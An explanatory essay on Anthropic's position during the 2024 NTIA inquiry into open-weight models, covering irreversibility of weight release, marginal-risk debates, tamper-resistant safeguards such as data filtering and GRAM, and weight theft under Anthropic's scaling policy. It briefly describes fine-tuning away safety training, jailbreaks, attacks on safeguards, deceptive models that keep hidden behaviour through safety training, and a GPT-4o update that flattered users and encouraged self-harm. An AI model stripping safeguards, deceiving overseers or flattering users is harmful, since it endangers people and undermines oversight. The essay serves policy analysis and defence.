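# Anthropic, the 2024 NTIA inquiry into open-weight models, and the irreversibility of weight release

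## What NTIA asked in 2024 and what is on record from Anthropic

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public how government should treat the most powerful open-weight models. NTIA is part of the US Commerce Department and advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. More than 300 companies, trade groups, think tanks and individuals replied, and NTIA published its report that July.

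Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, had a stake in the outcome because it sells access to its models without releasing their weights. It had also warned publicly about the possible consequences of open release, partly because a developer cannot recall weights once others have copies. People who agree that release is irreversible still disagree about what government should do.

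### Weights and downloads

A language model produces text by performing a very large number of calculations on the text it is given. The weights are the numbers it uses in those calculations. During training, the developer runs the model on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs, so the weights contain what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and powerful enough hardware can use the model without needing anything from the developer.

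Many of the best-known models are closed. Customers use them through a web page or through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model. The model runs on machines the developer controls, and customers receive only its answers. The developer can therefore watch for abuse, block certain requests and shut down accounts.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that came out of the inquiry, begins its explanation of open weights with customization. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data, and this takes much less money and skill than building a new model. Fine-tuning can teach the model a language that the developer neglected, or stop it from refusing dangerous requests. The developer can neither see what people do with their copies nor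 withdraw access. Users can also run the model on their own computers, which lets a hospital or bank avoid sending confidential records to an outside company but gives the same privacy to people with bad intentions.

People can misuse closed models too, either by bypassing their safeguards with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, or by abusing the fine-tuning services that some developers offer. NTIA judged that the developer of a closed model can counter such misuse, for example by moderating the data that customers send, but that these measures do not work reliably once the weights are public.

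There are several options between offering a model through a chat window and letting the public download it. A developer can give the weights only to vetted researchers, or release parts of a system in stages and watch what happens. This kind of controlled use is usually called "structured access". A company may also publish weights while keeping its code and training data private, so the term "open source", which many people used in 2023, can suggest that a download contains more than it does.

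### The executive order and the request for comment

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. In section 4.6, he told the Secretary of Commerce to work through NTIA and with the Secretary of State to consult the public about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The Secretary of Commerce was then to report to the president on the models' risks and benefits and recommend policies.

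NTIA's notice in the Federal Register (2024) repeated the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Such a model is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (the answers come from the training data itself, as when a model learns to predict the next word). It has at least tens of billions of parameters (in practice, weights) and works across a wide range of contexts. It also performs well, or "could be easily modified" to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control by deception.

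Under the order's wording on modification, an open-weight model that refuses to help with a weapon still counts if a downloader can easily train the refusal away. Technical safeguards do not take a model out of the category. But the size requirement does exclude some models. NTIA conceded in its report that many capable open-weight models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and so fell outside its scope.

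NTIA (2024) announced the request for comment on 21 February. The notice appeared in the Federal Register on 26 February under docket number NTIA-2023-0009, and commenters had until 27 March to respond. It had three paragraphs on the benefits of open models and one on the risks. The benefits listed included cheaper entry for small firms and universities, closer outside scrutiny, competition, and tools for people resisting authoritarian governments. The risks listed were misuse, weak accountability and the absence of monitoring, with fake intimate images and mass disinformation as examples.

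Nine numbered questions followed, most of them in several parts. NTIA first asked what "widely available" means, and whether it requires 10,000 holders of the weights, a million, or open publication. It also asked how long an open model takes to match a closed one. It then asked how the risks and benefits of open models compare with those of closed models. For security risks, it also asked for a comparison with other software and sources of information. NTIA later built its report around marginal risk, which is the risk that open release adds to what closed models and existing technology already make possible.

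The technical questions came closest to Anthropic's concerns. In its Federal Register notice, NTIA asked which evaluations could help determine the risks of releasing a model's weights, and whether safeguards can protect people once the weights are out. It also asked whether anyone can regain control of weights that have already spread, by accident or on purpose, and how costly and reliable any method would be. NTIA also asked about secure storage that might prevent an unintended leak, a question that applied to closed developers as well.

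The remaining questions dealt with licences, lessons from open-source software, the duties of hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, and whether the order's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations would remain a useful marker of risk. NTIA also asked for views on using "responsible capability scaling policies" to decide how available a model's weights should be. Anthropic had issued such a policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The RSP governs how the company manages catastrophic risks from its own models.

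### The missing submission

NTIA received 332 written comments, but it is unconfirmed whether Anthropic submitted one. No text of an Anthropic comment has appeared on the company's website or in press accounts, though the company may still have filed one.

The endnotes to NTIA's final report are weak evidence of whether Anthropic submitted a comment. They cite comments from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and dozens of others, but none from Anthropic. They do cite Anthropic's RSP and its January 2024 research paper on deceptive models that keep their hidden behaviour through safety training. NTIA had 332 comments to review, so it would have left many out of the endnotes.

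Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) could be mistaken for the missing filing. It dates from June 2023 and responds to a different NTIA request, on evaluating and auditing AI systems, but its docket number, NTIA-2023-0005, differs by only one digit from that of the 2024 inquiry. Amodei's July 2023 remarks to the Senate and the material Anthropic published on its website in March 2024 are better evidence of the company's views on open weights before mid-2024.

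### Amodei before the Senate, July 2023

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law on 25 July 2023, alongside the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) emphasized biology above all. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity specialists studying whether AI models could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that a person cannot find on Google or in a textbook. Models at the time could supply some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would supply all the missing steps within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. He only outlined the findings and offered senators private briefings, so outsiders could check little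 of the evidence.

Anthropic had trained Claude to be less likely to answer harmful biological requests and had built systems to identify and disrupt users who broke its rules. But Amodei pointed out that other people need not take such precautions. They could build a model from scratch, steal one from a company's servers, or "repurpose open-source models" if powerful enough ones became available. He was describing a danger from open models that did not yet exist, and he did not claim that those of 2023 could help anyone make a weapon.

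In his recommendation on securing the AI supply chain, Amodei listed trained systems as vulnerable to "export" through "cybertheft or uncontrolled release". He proposed stringent security standards for companies like his own to prevent theft, but no measure there against release. His next recommendation would have covered release by requiring new models to pass a battery of safety tests before going to the public or to customers. He said Congress could make those tests mandatory for all models, and such a law would apply to public downloads as well as paid services. Amodei accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and said that this "may be a necessary outcome".

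Amodei was blunter in person. According to Senator Blumenthal's office, which published extracts from the hearing, he said that the scaling of open-source models was "going down a very dangerous path", and that a model released in an uncontrolled manner is "entirely out of your hands". The extracts omit a concession to the same senators, quoted by SmarterX, which publishes commentary on the AI industry, that "in most scientific fields, open source is a good thing". He objected to the growing scale of the models and did not reject open release as such.

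Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, had raised the opposite fear at the start of the afternoon. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he asked his colleagues to imagine AI in the hands of "one or two or three corporations" that were practically governments themselves. Hawley was not talking about open weights, but anyone who wants powerful models to stay on company servers has to answer that concern, which is harder for a witness who runs one of the companies.

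### The testing post of March 2024

*Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) is Anthropic's fullest statement on open models from this period. Anthropic published the blog post on 25 March, two days before NTIA's deadline. The timing suggests a possible connection, but the post does not mention NTIA or its request and was not a submission to the inquiry.

In most of the post, Anthropic argues that outsiders should test the largest AI systems. It proposed a fast automated screen, followed by a slower examination, probably by human experts, of any system the screen flagged. It expected the law to require some form of outside testing eventually. National security seemed to Anthropic the natural place for government to start, with tests of whether a model could meaningfully speed up the creation of biological weapons or carry out complex cyberattacks.

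Anthropic began its discussion of openness by acknowledging that much of modern AI grew out of published research and models, including the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It added that open software has a long record of improving security because more people can look for its flaws. The company then wrote that the "vast majority of AI systems today (perhaps even all of them)" were safe to release openly and would remain so. But it said the norms for release would have to change for future frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, if they could do serious harm. Anthropic called whether they could do such harm a "key and unresolved point".

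The practical argument uses a hypothetical developer that discovers its model is capable of some serious misuse. If the developer has kept the weights, it can add classifiers that detect and block attempts at that misuse. It can also restrict fine-tuning to customers whose identity it has checked and who have signed a contract not to train the model towards the misuse. If it wants to publish the weights, it has to train the model to resist the misuse and make sure that training holds up when others fine-tune the model on data chosen to undo it. In a footnote, Anthropic observed that such fine-tuning is relatively easy and described a technique for preventing it as something that somebody might one day develop.

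Anthropic wanted the same tests for open and closed models. Using the same tests is fair, but the consequences of failing them are very unequal. A closed model that fails can still be released behind filters and identity checks. In 2024 there was no dependable way to fix an open-weight model that failed, and NTIA said in its report a few months later that technical understanding of how well different safeguards work was still limited. The proposal would therefore not restrict a harmless open model, but it would come close to forbidding publication of a dangerous one. Anthropic did not say this explicitly, though it did call its approach "inherently very costly".

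Anthropic described itself as "not an impartial actor", since it mainly develops proprietary systems, and said it lacked the legitimacy to decide what should be acceptable in open ones. It wanted trusted third parties to define a narrow set of serious misuses and develop tests that people on all sides would accept. It also said that ideas like its own about open models are prone to regulatory capture, in which a rich company bends the rules to suit itself. Admitting the conflict of interest does not remove it, but independent testing is a suitable remedy because a tester independent of Anthropic could find that an open model is safe.

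Anthropic mostly asked the government to increase funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, provide computing power for academic researchers, and test for capabilities that bear on national security. It wanted few legal mandates and spoke of a "minimal viable policy". The company offered very little evidence about open models in particular. The passage on openness names no dangerous open model and reports no experiment or incident, so it reads as a statement of what Anthropic would want if its fears came true.

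In his testimony eight months earlier, Amodei had said the danger was two to three years away and had raised the possibility of mandatory tests for all models. In March 2024, Anthropic gave no date and wanted its testing regime to cover only a narrow set of the most computationally intensive systems. Neither document contains a request that the government block the release of any model that existed at the time.

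## Why released weights cannot be recalled, and what follows from that

Amodei told senators in 2023 that a model released in an uncontrolled manner is "entirely out of your hands", and defenders of open models also accept this. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot get them back. It loses, to varying degrees, the ability to withdraw the model, keep the safeguards in place, see how people use it, and make them switch to a corrected version.

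### What a developer gives up

A developer that regrets a release can delete the files and ask hosting sites such as Hugging Face to do the same. This slows new downloads but doesn't affect existing copies, which their holders can pass on. NTIA gave the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released through BitTorrent in December 2023. BitTorrent users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. NTIA concluded that nobody can feasibly reverse the release of weights, but suggested that legal takedown requests might work better against very large or popular models, which are more likely to run in commercial data centres.

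Safeguards are also easy to remove. The filters that check prompts and answers are separate programs, which a downloader can leave switched off. Removing refusals trained into the weights takes a little more work. NTIA cited a 2023 experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B, a Meta chat model, for less than $200 without damaging its performance. By comparison, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) estimated that training the whole Llama 2 family would cost around $6 million at the cloud prices of the time. The low cost of removing the safety training does not show that the altered model was dangerous.

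The third loss is oversight. In its comment to NTIA, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. OpenAI wrote that it could not have done this if it had released the weights, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the company. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells access to closed models, and it did not say how much harm it had prevented. Hackers who lose their accounts can also switch to someone else's open model. Even so, a developer cannot cut off people who run its released weights on their own hardware. Some oversight survives when people rent an open model from a hosting company, because the developer may be able to arrange monitoring with the host, as Kapoor and colleagues pointed out.

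Lastly, the developer cannot make anyone install a correction. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrasted this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could publish an improved gpt-oss, but people could keep using the old one for as long as they wanted. This permanence benefits researchers. Closed developers regularly retire old models, and Kapoor and colleagues noted that researchers then cannot repeat experiments they ran on them.

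### When waiting is worth the cost

Irreversibility matters when a developer is unsure whether a model is dangerous and could find out by waiting. A developer that waits can still release the model later, but it cannot withdraw a released model that turns out to be dangerous. Irreversibility is not itself a harm. If nobody can do serious damage with a model, the developer loses nothing by being unable to withdraw it, and users know that nobody can take it away.

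OpenAI took this approach with GPT-2, its 2019 language model. The company was unsure whether people would use it for things like phishing emails, so it released a series of versions over time and watched what happened. After seeing no significant misuse, it published the full weights.

An invented example shows when such a delay pays off. The numbers do not describe any real model. Suppose that open release produces a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, and that there is a 5% chance the model is dangerous. If it is, releasing it adds harm of size H. On average, releasing now is then worth

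20 − 0.05H.

Alternatively, the developer can offer gated access in the first period, for example through an API or to vetted researchers. This produces only 60% of the benefit of open release, or 6, but reveals any danger before it causes harm. In the second period the developer releases the model only if it is safe, which adds 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 on average and brings the expected value of waiting to 15.5.

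Waiting is better if H is greater than 90, because it gives up 4.5 in expected benefit to avoid a one-in-twenty chance of H, and 4.5 × 20 = 90. That threshold is four and a half times the total benefit of open release over both periods. With a risk this small, the case for waiting depends on the possible harm being severe. Someone considering engineered pandemics may therefore want a delay that would make no sense to someone considering spam.

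The result is sensitive to the assumptions. The table changes one at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Assumption | Waiting wins if H exceeds |
|---|---|
| Original example | 90 |
| The chance of danger is 1% | 410 |
| The chance of danger is 20% | 30 |
| Gated access gives 90% of the benefit | 30 |
| Gated access reveals a danger only half the time | 170 |
| The developer can recall a dangerous model after one period, avoiding half the harm | 160 |

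The last row isolates the effect of irreversibility. If recall were possible, only a much larger harm would justify waiting. The example assumes that no other developer releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime. If one does, the developer that waited has given up some benefit and prevented little or no harm.

In practice, gated access may not reveal the danger, because a model that behaves well behind an API may behave very differently after someone fine-tunes it. OpenAI told NTIA that a rigorous assessment before an open release should cover the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning. Few developers appear to do this. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harmful purposes as a test before release.

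### The marginal-risk objection

H counts only the damage people could not have done without the model. If misuse of a dangerous model would cause damage of 200, but people could already cause 150 of that with a search engine or public models, H is 50. Releasing now is then worth 17.5 and waiting is still worth 15.5, so the developer should release now.

H is therefore a measure of marginal risk, and Kapoor and colleagues developed a framework for judging claims about it. Their team included academics as well as employees of Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that publish or host open models. They agreed that releasing weights is "irreversible" but objected that researchers had not shown how much risk open release adds.

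Under their framework, an analyst has six things to do:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe how much of this misuse already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with closed models and older technology.
5. Judge how easily new defences could deal with the added risk.
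6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The comparison matters in biology, for example, where researchers had found that open models can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. Kapoor and colleagues replied that this information was already on the internet. They also cited two 2024 studies that found language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone.

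They then applied the framework to seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse: spear-phishing (scam messages tailored to the victim), cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material. They judged the analysis incomplete in six. In a comment to NTIA, published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), many of the same researchers wrote that these six studies did not provide "persuasive evidence" of marginal risk. They considered the seventh, a 2023 study of child sexual abuse material, complete. It showed that open models had added a risk that existing defences did not satisfactorily address.

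This finding rests on one study per area, which is too little to show that an entire field lacks evidence, and Kapoor and colleagues said that an incomplete analysis was not necessarily flawed. In their preliminary assessments, they rated the marginal risk as low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically but considerable for fake intimate images. People can fine-tune open image models to depict a specific person, and many of these models run on an ordinary laptop or phone. The low rating for software vulnerabilities depended on defenders continuing to have better tools than attackers.

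The evidence was also about models from 2023 and early 2024. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) collects later warnings from closed developers. Anthropic said it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Neither company had shown that its model would enable an attack. But *Deep Ignorance* estimates that open models are only six to twelve months behind closed ones, so developers of open models would soon face the same uncertainty.

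### Evidence that arrives too late

The reply to the marginal-risk objection is that evidence of marginal risk may come too late. Researchers mostly study models that are already public. As NTIA pointed out, their results provide a baseline for comparison but cannot measure in advance what the next release will add. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after that model's release. The developer of a closed model can still add a filter or withdraw the model at that point, but for an open model, the evidence is useful mainly for decisions about other models.

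Anyone who demands proof of harm before restricting an open model may therefore be demanding evidence that only releasing it can produce. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem when they said their framework does not cover unforeseen dangers. They also said it is not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model, because it does not weigh benefits against risks.

Once a model is public, it also becomes part of the baseline of existing technology against which analysts judge the next one. A series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, could therefore pass every comparison while the total risk grew. NTIA cautioned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one.

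NTIA's partial solution was to watch closed models, because they usually gain new capabilities first. It called the time before open models catch up the "policymaking runway". Commenters disagreed about its length. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put it at about a year and a half. Stability AI, which releases open models, said the time open developers needed to approach a closed model's performance had fallen from about 28 months to eight to ten. Meta said no general estimate was possible. If the lag is under a year, as Casper and colleagues also believe, officials have less than a year to test a closed model, understand the result and act on it.

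The objection and the reply are compatible. Marginal risk is the right measure of H, since a model shouldn't be blamed for harm that would have happened anyway. But because release is irreversible, someone has to estimate H beforehand by testing the new model itself. The remaining disagreement is about what to do when those tests are inconclusive, and there the severity of the possible harm matters more than the framework.

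### Safeguards meant to survive release

A developer would have less need to recall a model if downloaders could not make it dangerous. The developer still could not withdraw copies, see how people used them or correct them, but it would regain some control over safeguards.

Progress on safeguards that resist fine-tuning has been slow. Casper and colleagues reviewed methods for training a model to refuse harmful requests or "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Attackers can generally undo this training within dozens of fine-tuning steps, where a step is one update to the weights. Designers of tougher defences often report much greater resistance, but when other teams attack those defences, the best last only several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps might cost an attacker only tens of dollars and take a few minutes. Casper and colleagues concluded that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard,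 so developers can only hope to make the process sufficiently burdensome.

Inconsistent testing has made defences difficult to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) found that researchers were using different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. It introduced a common set of tests and ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models.

The most promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model during training. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. They searched every document for suspicious terms. The stricter filter discarded every document with at least two such terms, which removed about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those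 it judged harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

The filtered models did poorly on biology questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons, with no measurable loss in their other abilities. They also resisted an attacker who fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats. This was more than ten times the resistance provided by the best methods that developers apply after training.

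However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Adding a second defence helped, but none of the defences the team tried withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. The models were also small, and the questions measured knowledge, not the ability to help someone carry out an attack. Casper and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss.

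Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model withholds it from everyone, including vaccine researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to make such knowledge removable instead. Most of the team worked at AE Studio, an AI research company, and two members worked at Anthropic. The method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a module for each sensitive subject, made up of a small group of extra neurons in each layer of the model. When the model trains on a virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word. Training always updates the module but updates the general weights only some of the time, so most of the specialist knowledge collects in the module. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of that knowledge.

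To measure what remains, Roland and colleagues compared each model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. The score is the fraction of its training the ordinary model had completed when it predicted text on the subject equally well. A model that scores 0.5 therefore matches the ordinary model halfway through training, and one that scores 1 matches it at the end. In a first test, on children's stories sorted by topic, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. On one topic it was meant to forget, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering scored 0.65.

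The team then trained models with 800 million parameters on web pages, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering. A developer can switch each of the four modules on or off, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. When the researchers removed the labels from half the training data, GRAM did better than filtering, scoring 0.60 on forgotten subjects against 0.85 (lower is better). This could matter in practice because no developer can label everything correctly.

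GRAM's resistance to tampering is less well established. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about half a million tokens from the forgotten subjects, and GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. But O'Brien and colleagues had used 600 times as much text in their strongest attacks. Roland and colleagues acknowledged that they simulated an attacker with limited resources and that a stronger one should be able to recover some of the knowledge.

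They also tested models of up to 5 billion parameters and found that the gap between kept and forgotten subjects widened with size. But they measured that gap relative to an ordinary model of the same size. In a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, Roland and colleagues noted that the larger models were still better than smaller ones at the forgotten subjects in absolute terms. A regulator who cares about what an attacker can do would need an absolute measure.

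Roland and colleagues suggested that a developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing a model's weights. Downloaders would then have no hidden module to switch back on, and the developer could keep the full version for vetted customers. In July 2026, Anthropic published a statement by Amodei that mentioned the work as a promising route to safer open models. A developer that wanted only a public model could filter its training data instead, so GRAM mainly helps developers that want both versions without paying for two training runs.

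The method is far from ready for this. The team measured how well models predict text but not how well they perform real tasks, and did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too closely tied to useful knowledge to separate. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* said the company had not used GRAM in any production models and was not sure it ever would.

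GRAM has to be part of a model's original training, whereas a later method, described in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), works on a model that is already trained. It moves hazardous knowledge into added components that the developer removes before release. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a way to prepare a model before release so that it resists later learning a forbidden skill it never had.

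The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that less than a month after the release of Evo, an open biology model, someone had fine-tuned it on specialist data about the protein shells of viruses that infect humans. Other teams have often broken defences that looked strong in their designers' own tests, so developers should not rely on either new method until outsiders have attacked it.

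## How the argument carries over to the theft of closed weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights to other hardware escapes the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans, just as someone who downloads an open model does. When Anthropic tightened security for the launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it wrote that weights, "if compromised, could allow users to access our models without deployment protections". The thief can also remove any trained refusals by fine-tuning the model.

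Anthropic therefore tests its closed models as if someone might steal them. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic required testers to use models without safety training and to consider what a realistic attacker could add through fine-tuning and expert prompting. It also left a margin in case a thief improved the model in the months after testing.

### Release, theft and leaks

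A person can do the same things with a stolen copy of the weights as with a published one. Theft and release are less alike in who has copies and what good those copies do.

Publishing the weights gives them to everyone, including academics, businesses and security teams. A thief may keep the copy private, so that nobody else benefits. Outsiders then cannot study the model for weaknesses or use it to prepare defences, and may not know the theft happened. Fewer people can misuse a private copy, but they are likely to be unusually capable. Stealing well-guarded weights and running a very large model both take skill and money, so a criminal organisation or an intelligence service is more likely to manage it than a lone amateur.

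Whether release or theft is worse depends on the danger. If a model could help people with little training make a known weapon, release is worse because it reaches so many of them, while a state with its own weapons scientists would gain little from a theft. For military power or surveillance, theft by one government could be worse, since release would at least give other governments the same model. Amodei raised a related concern in Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, writing that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and handed only to China's army and its Ministry of State Security.

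A stolen copy can also become public if the thief posts it or fails to guard it. The developer is then in the same position as after a release, except that it did not choose the timing and could not remove dangerous knowledge first. The benefits are also smaller because hospitals and companies, unlike criminals, would hesitate to use stolen weights.

The invented example used earlier to compare releasing with waiting can show how much a leak matters. If H, the harm from a dangerous model, is 200, waiting is better than releasing immediately by 5.5. Now suppose that the weights have a probability t of leaking at the start of the waiting period, and that a leak is worth the same as a release. Waiting is then better by only

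5.5 × (1 − t).

The developer's gain from holding the weights back is 4.4 if the chance of a leak is 20%, and 2.75 if it is 50%. Poor security reduces this gain but does not make release the better choice here. The calculation leaves out private theft by a hostile state, which could make holding the weights back worse than publishing them.

### Which thieves Anthropic planned for

In the first version of the RSP, Anthropic (2023) set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which require stronger protection for more capable models and are loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic separated the risks of letting people use a model from those "that arise from merely possessing" it. Because of the risks of possession, it promised to have ASL-3 security in place before training any model that required it, even if no customer ever used that model.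 It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 and did not think possessing such a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic also considered the release of weights in this version. An ASL-3 model had to withstand experts trying to extract dangerous help from it, in every form the company offered. Anthropic warned that this might be "difficult or impossible" if it released the weights, because users could fine-tune the safeguards away. Even some ASL-2 commitments would mean little after a release. For example, Anthropic had promised to filter the data that customers use for automated fine-tuning, but it could not filter the data of people who fine-tune their own copies.

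Later versions changed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop.

| RSP version | Thieves Anthropic aimed to stop at ASL-3 | Thieves it did not aim to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Non-state attackers; for states, theft should at least be expensive | States willing to bear the expense |
| 2.0 (October 2024) and 2.1 (March 2025) | Hacktivists, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that use untargeted methods | State programmes that target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, and highly sophisticated insiders working for a state |
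| 2.2 (May 2025) | The same outsiders, and employees who have no access to systems that process the weights | The same outsiders, all insiders working for a state, and any employee who has such access or can request it |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | No new list; Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | No new list |

The largest change for outsiders came in version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which put targeted attacks by states out of scope. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. This is plausible for a model whose main danger is helping beginners, but it covers only a state's own use of the model. A state could also pass the weights to an armed group or lose them to another thief.

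Version 2.0 also committed Anthropic to deleting a model's weights as a last resort, if the model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic could not secure it even with temporary measures. A closed developer can do this as long as it holds the only copies.

The change on insiders took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic explained that the biological and chemical threats that worried it involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought theft was less likely to cause this than a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards. It added that few employees were capable of stealing the weights. But a single employee could give the weights to a large number of people by posting them online, so the argument also requires such a leak to be unlikely.

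Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having determined that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new security controls. Employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access is temporary. These requirements make theft harder for some of the insiders whom Anthropic had just excluded from the standard. About 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or related tasks, near the bottom of the 5–10% it had expected to need.

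One control that Anthropic considered more unusual limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because a model's weights are large, a low limit makes them slow to copy. If a model filled one terabyte, a thief could copy it in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second but would need about three months at one megabit per second, which would give the security team time to notice. In 2025 the control was still preliminary. Anthropic expected to lower the limits enough to make undetected theft very difficult, but it had not yet done so.

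### From requirements to recommendations

Anthropic planned to strengthen security as its models improved. In its 2023 sketch of ASL-4, it suggested that theft should be prohibitively costly for states, even if many employees and the model itself helped them. Version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) made part of this a requirement for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Such a model would need at least ASL-4 security, which would protect against theft by states.

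Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that arrangement in February. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Its stated reason is that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The split remains in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. That commitment goes further than its recommendation to the industry, which mentions only precautions against opportunistic theft.

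For a more dangerous model, one that could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to SL4, a level defined by the research organisation RAND. It promises only protection at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes RAND's SL3 as strong enough to deter non-state hackers and the higher levels as meant to deter states.

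Anthropic also recommends SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and it reported in April that it had launched them (Anthropic, 2026). The plan does not require the projects to succeed before Anthropic trains such a model. Version 3.4 also no longer contains the promise to delete weights that the company cannot secure.

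Anthropic still has some conditional commitments, though it decides whether their conditions are met. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model able to automate AI research, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions as far as it can judge them.

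The case against acting alone is less convincing for protection against theft than for other safeguards. A careful developer might keep training so that reckless rivals do not overtake it, but if those rivals can steal its weights, its training advances them too.

Anthropic has also changed how it treats risks from other companies' models. In 2023 it left those models out of the baseline when it set a safety level, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Under version 3.4 it may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add relatively little to the risk others already pose. This resembles the marginal-risk argument for open release. If Anthropic uses this justification, it must publish a comparison with its competitors. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a governance body that oversees the company) must approve.

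Stealing a closed model gains a thief little if an equally capable open model is available. If open models are six to twelve months behind closed ones, as O'Brien and colleagues estimated, protecting a leading model's weights mainly delays others' access to equivalent capabilities by that long.

### The commercial interest in closed weights

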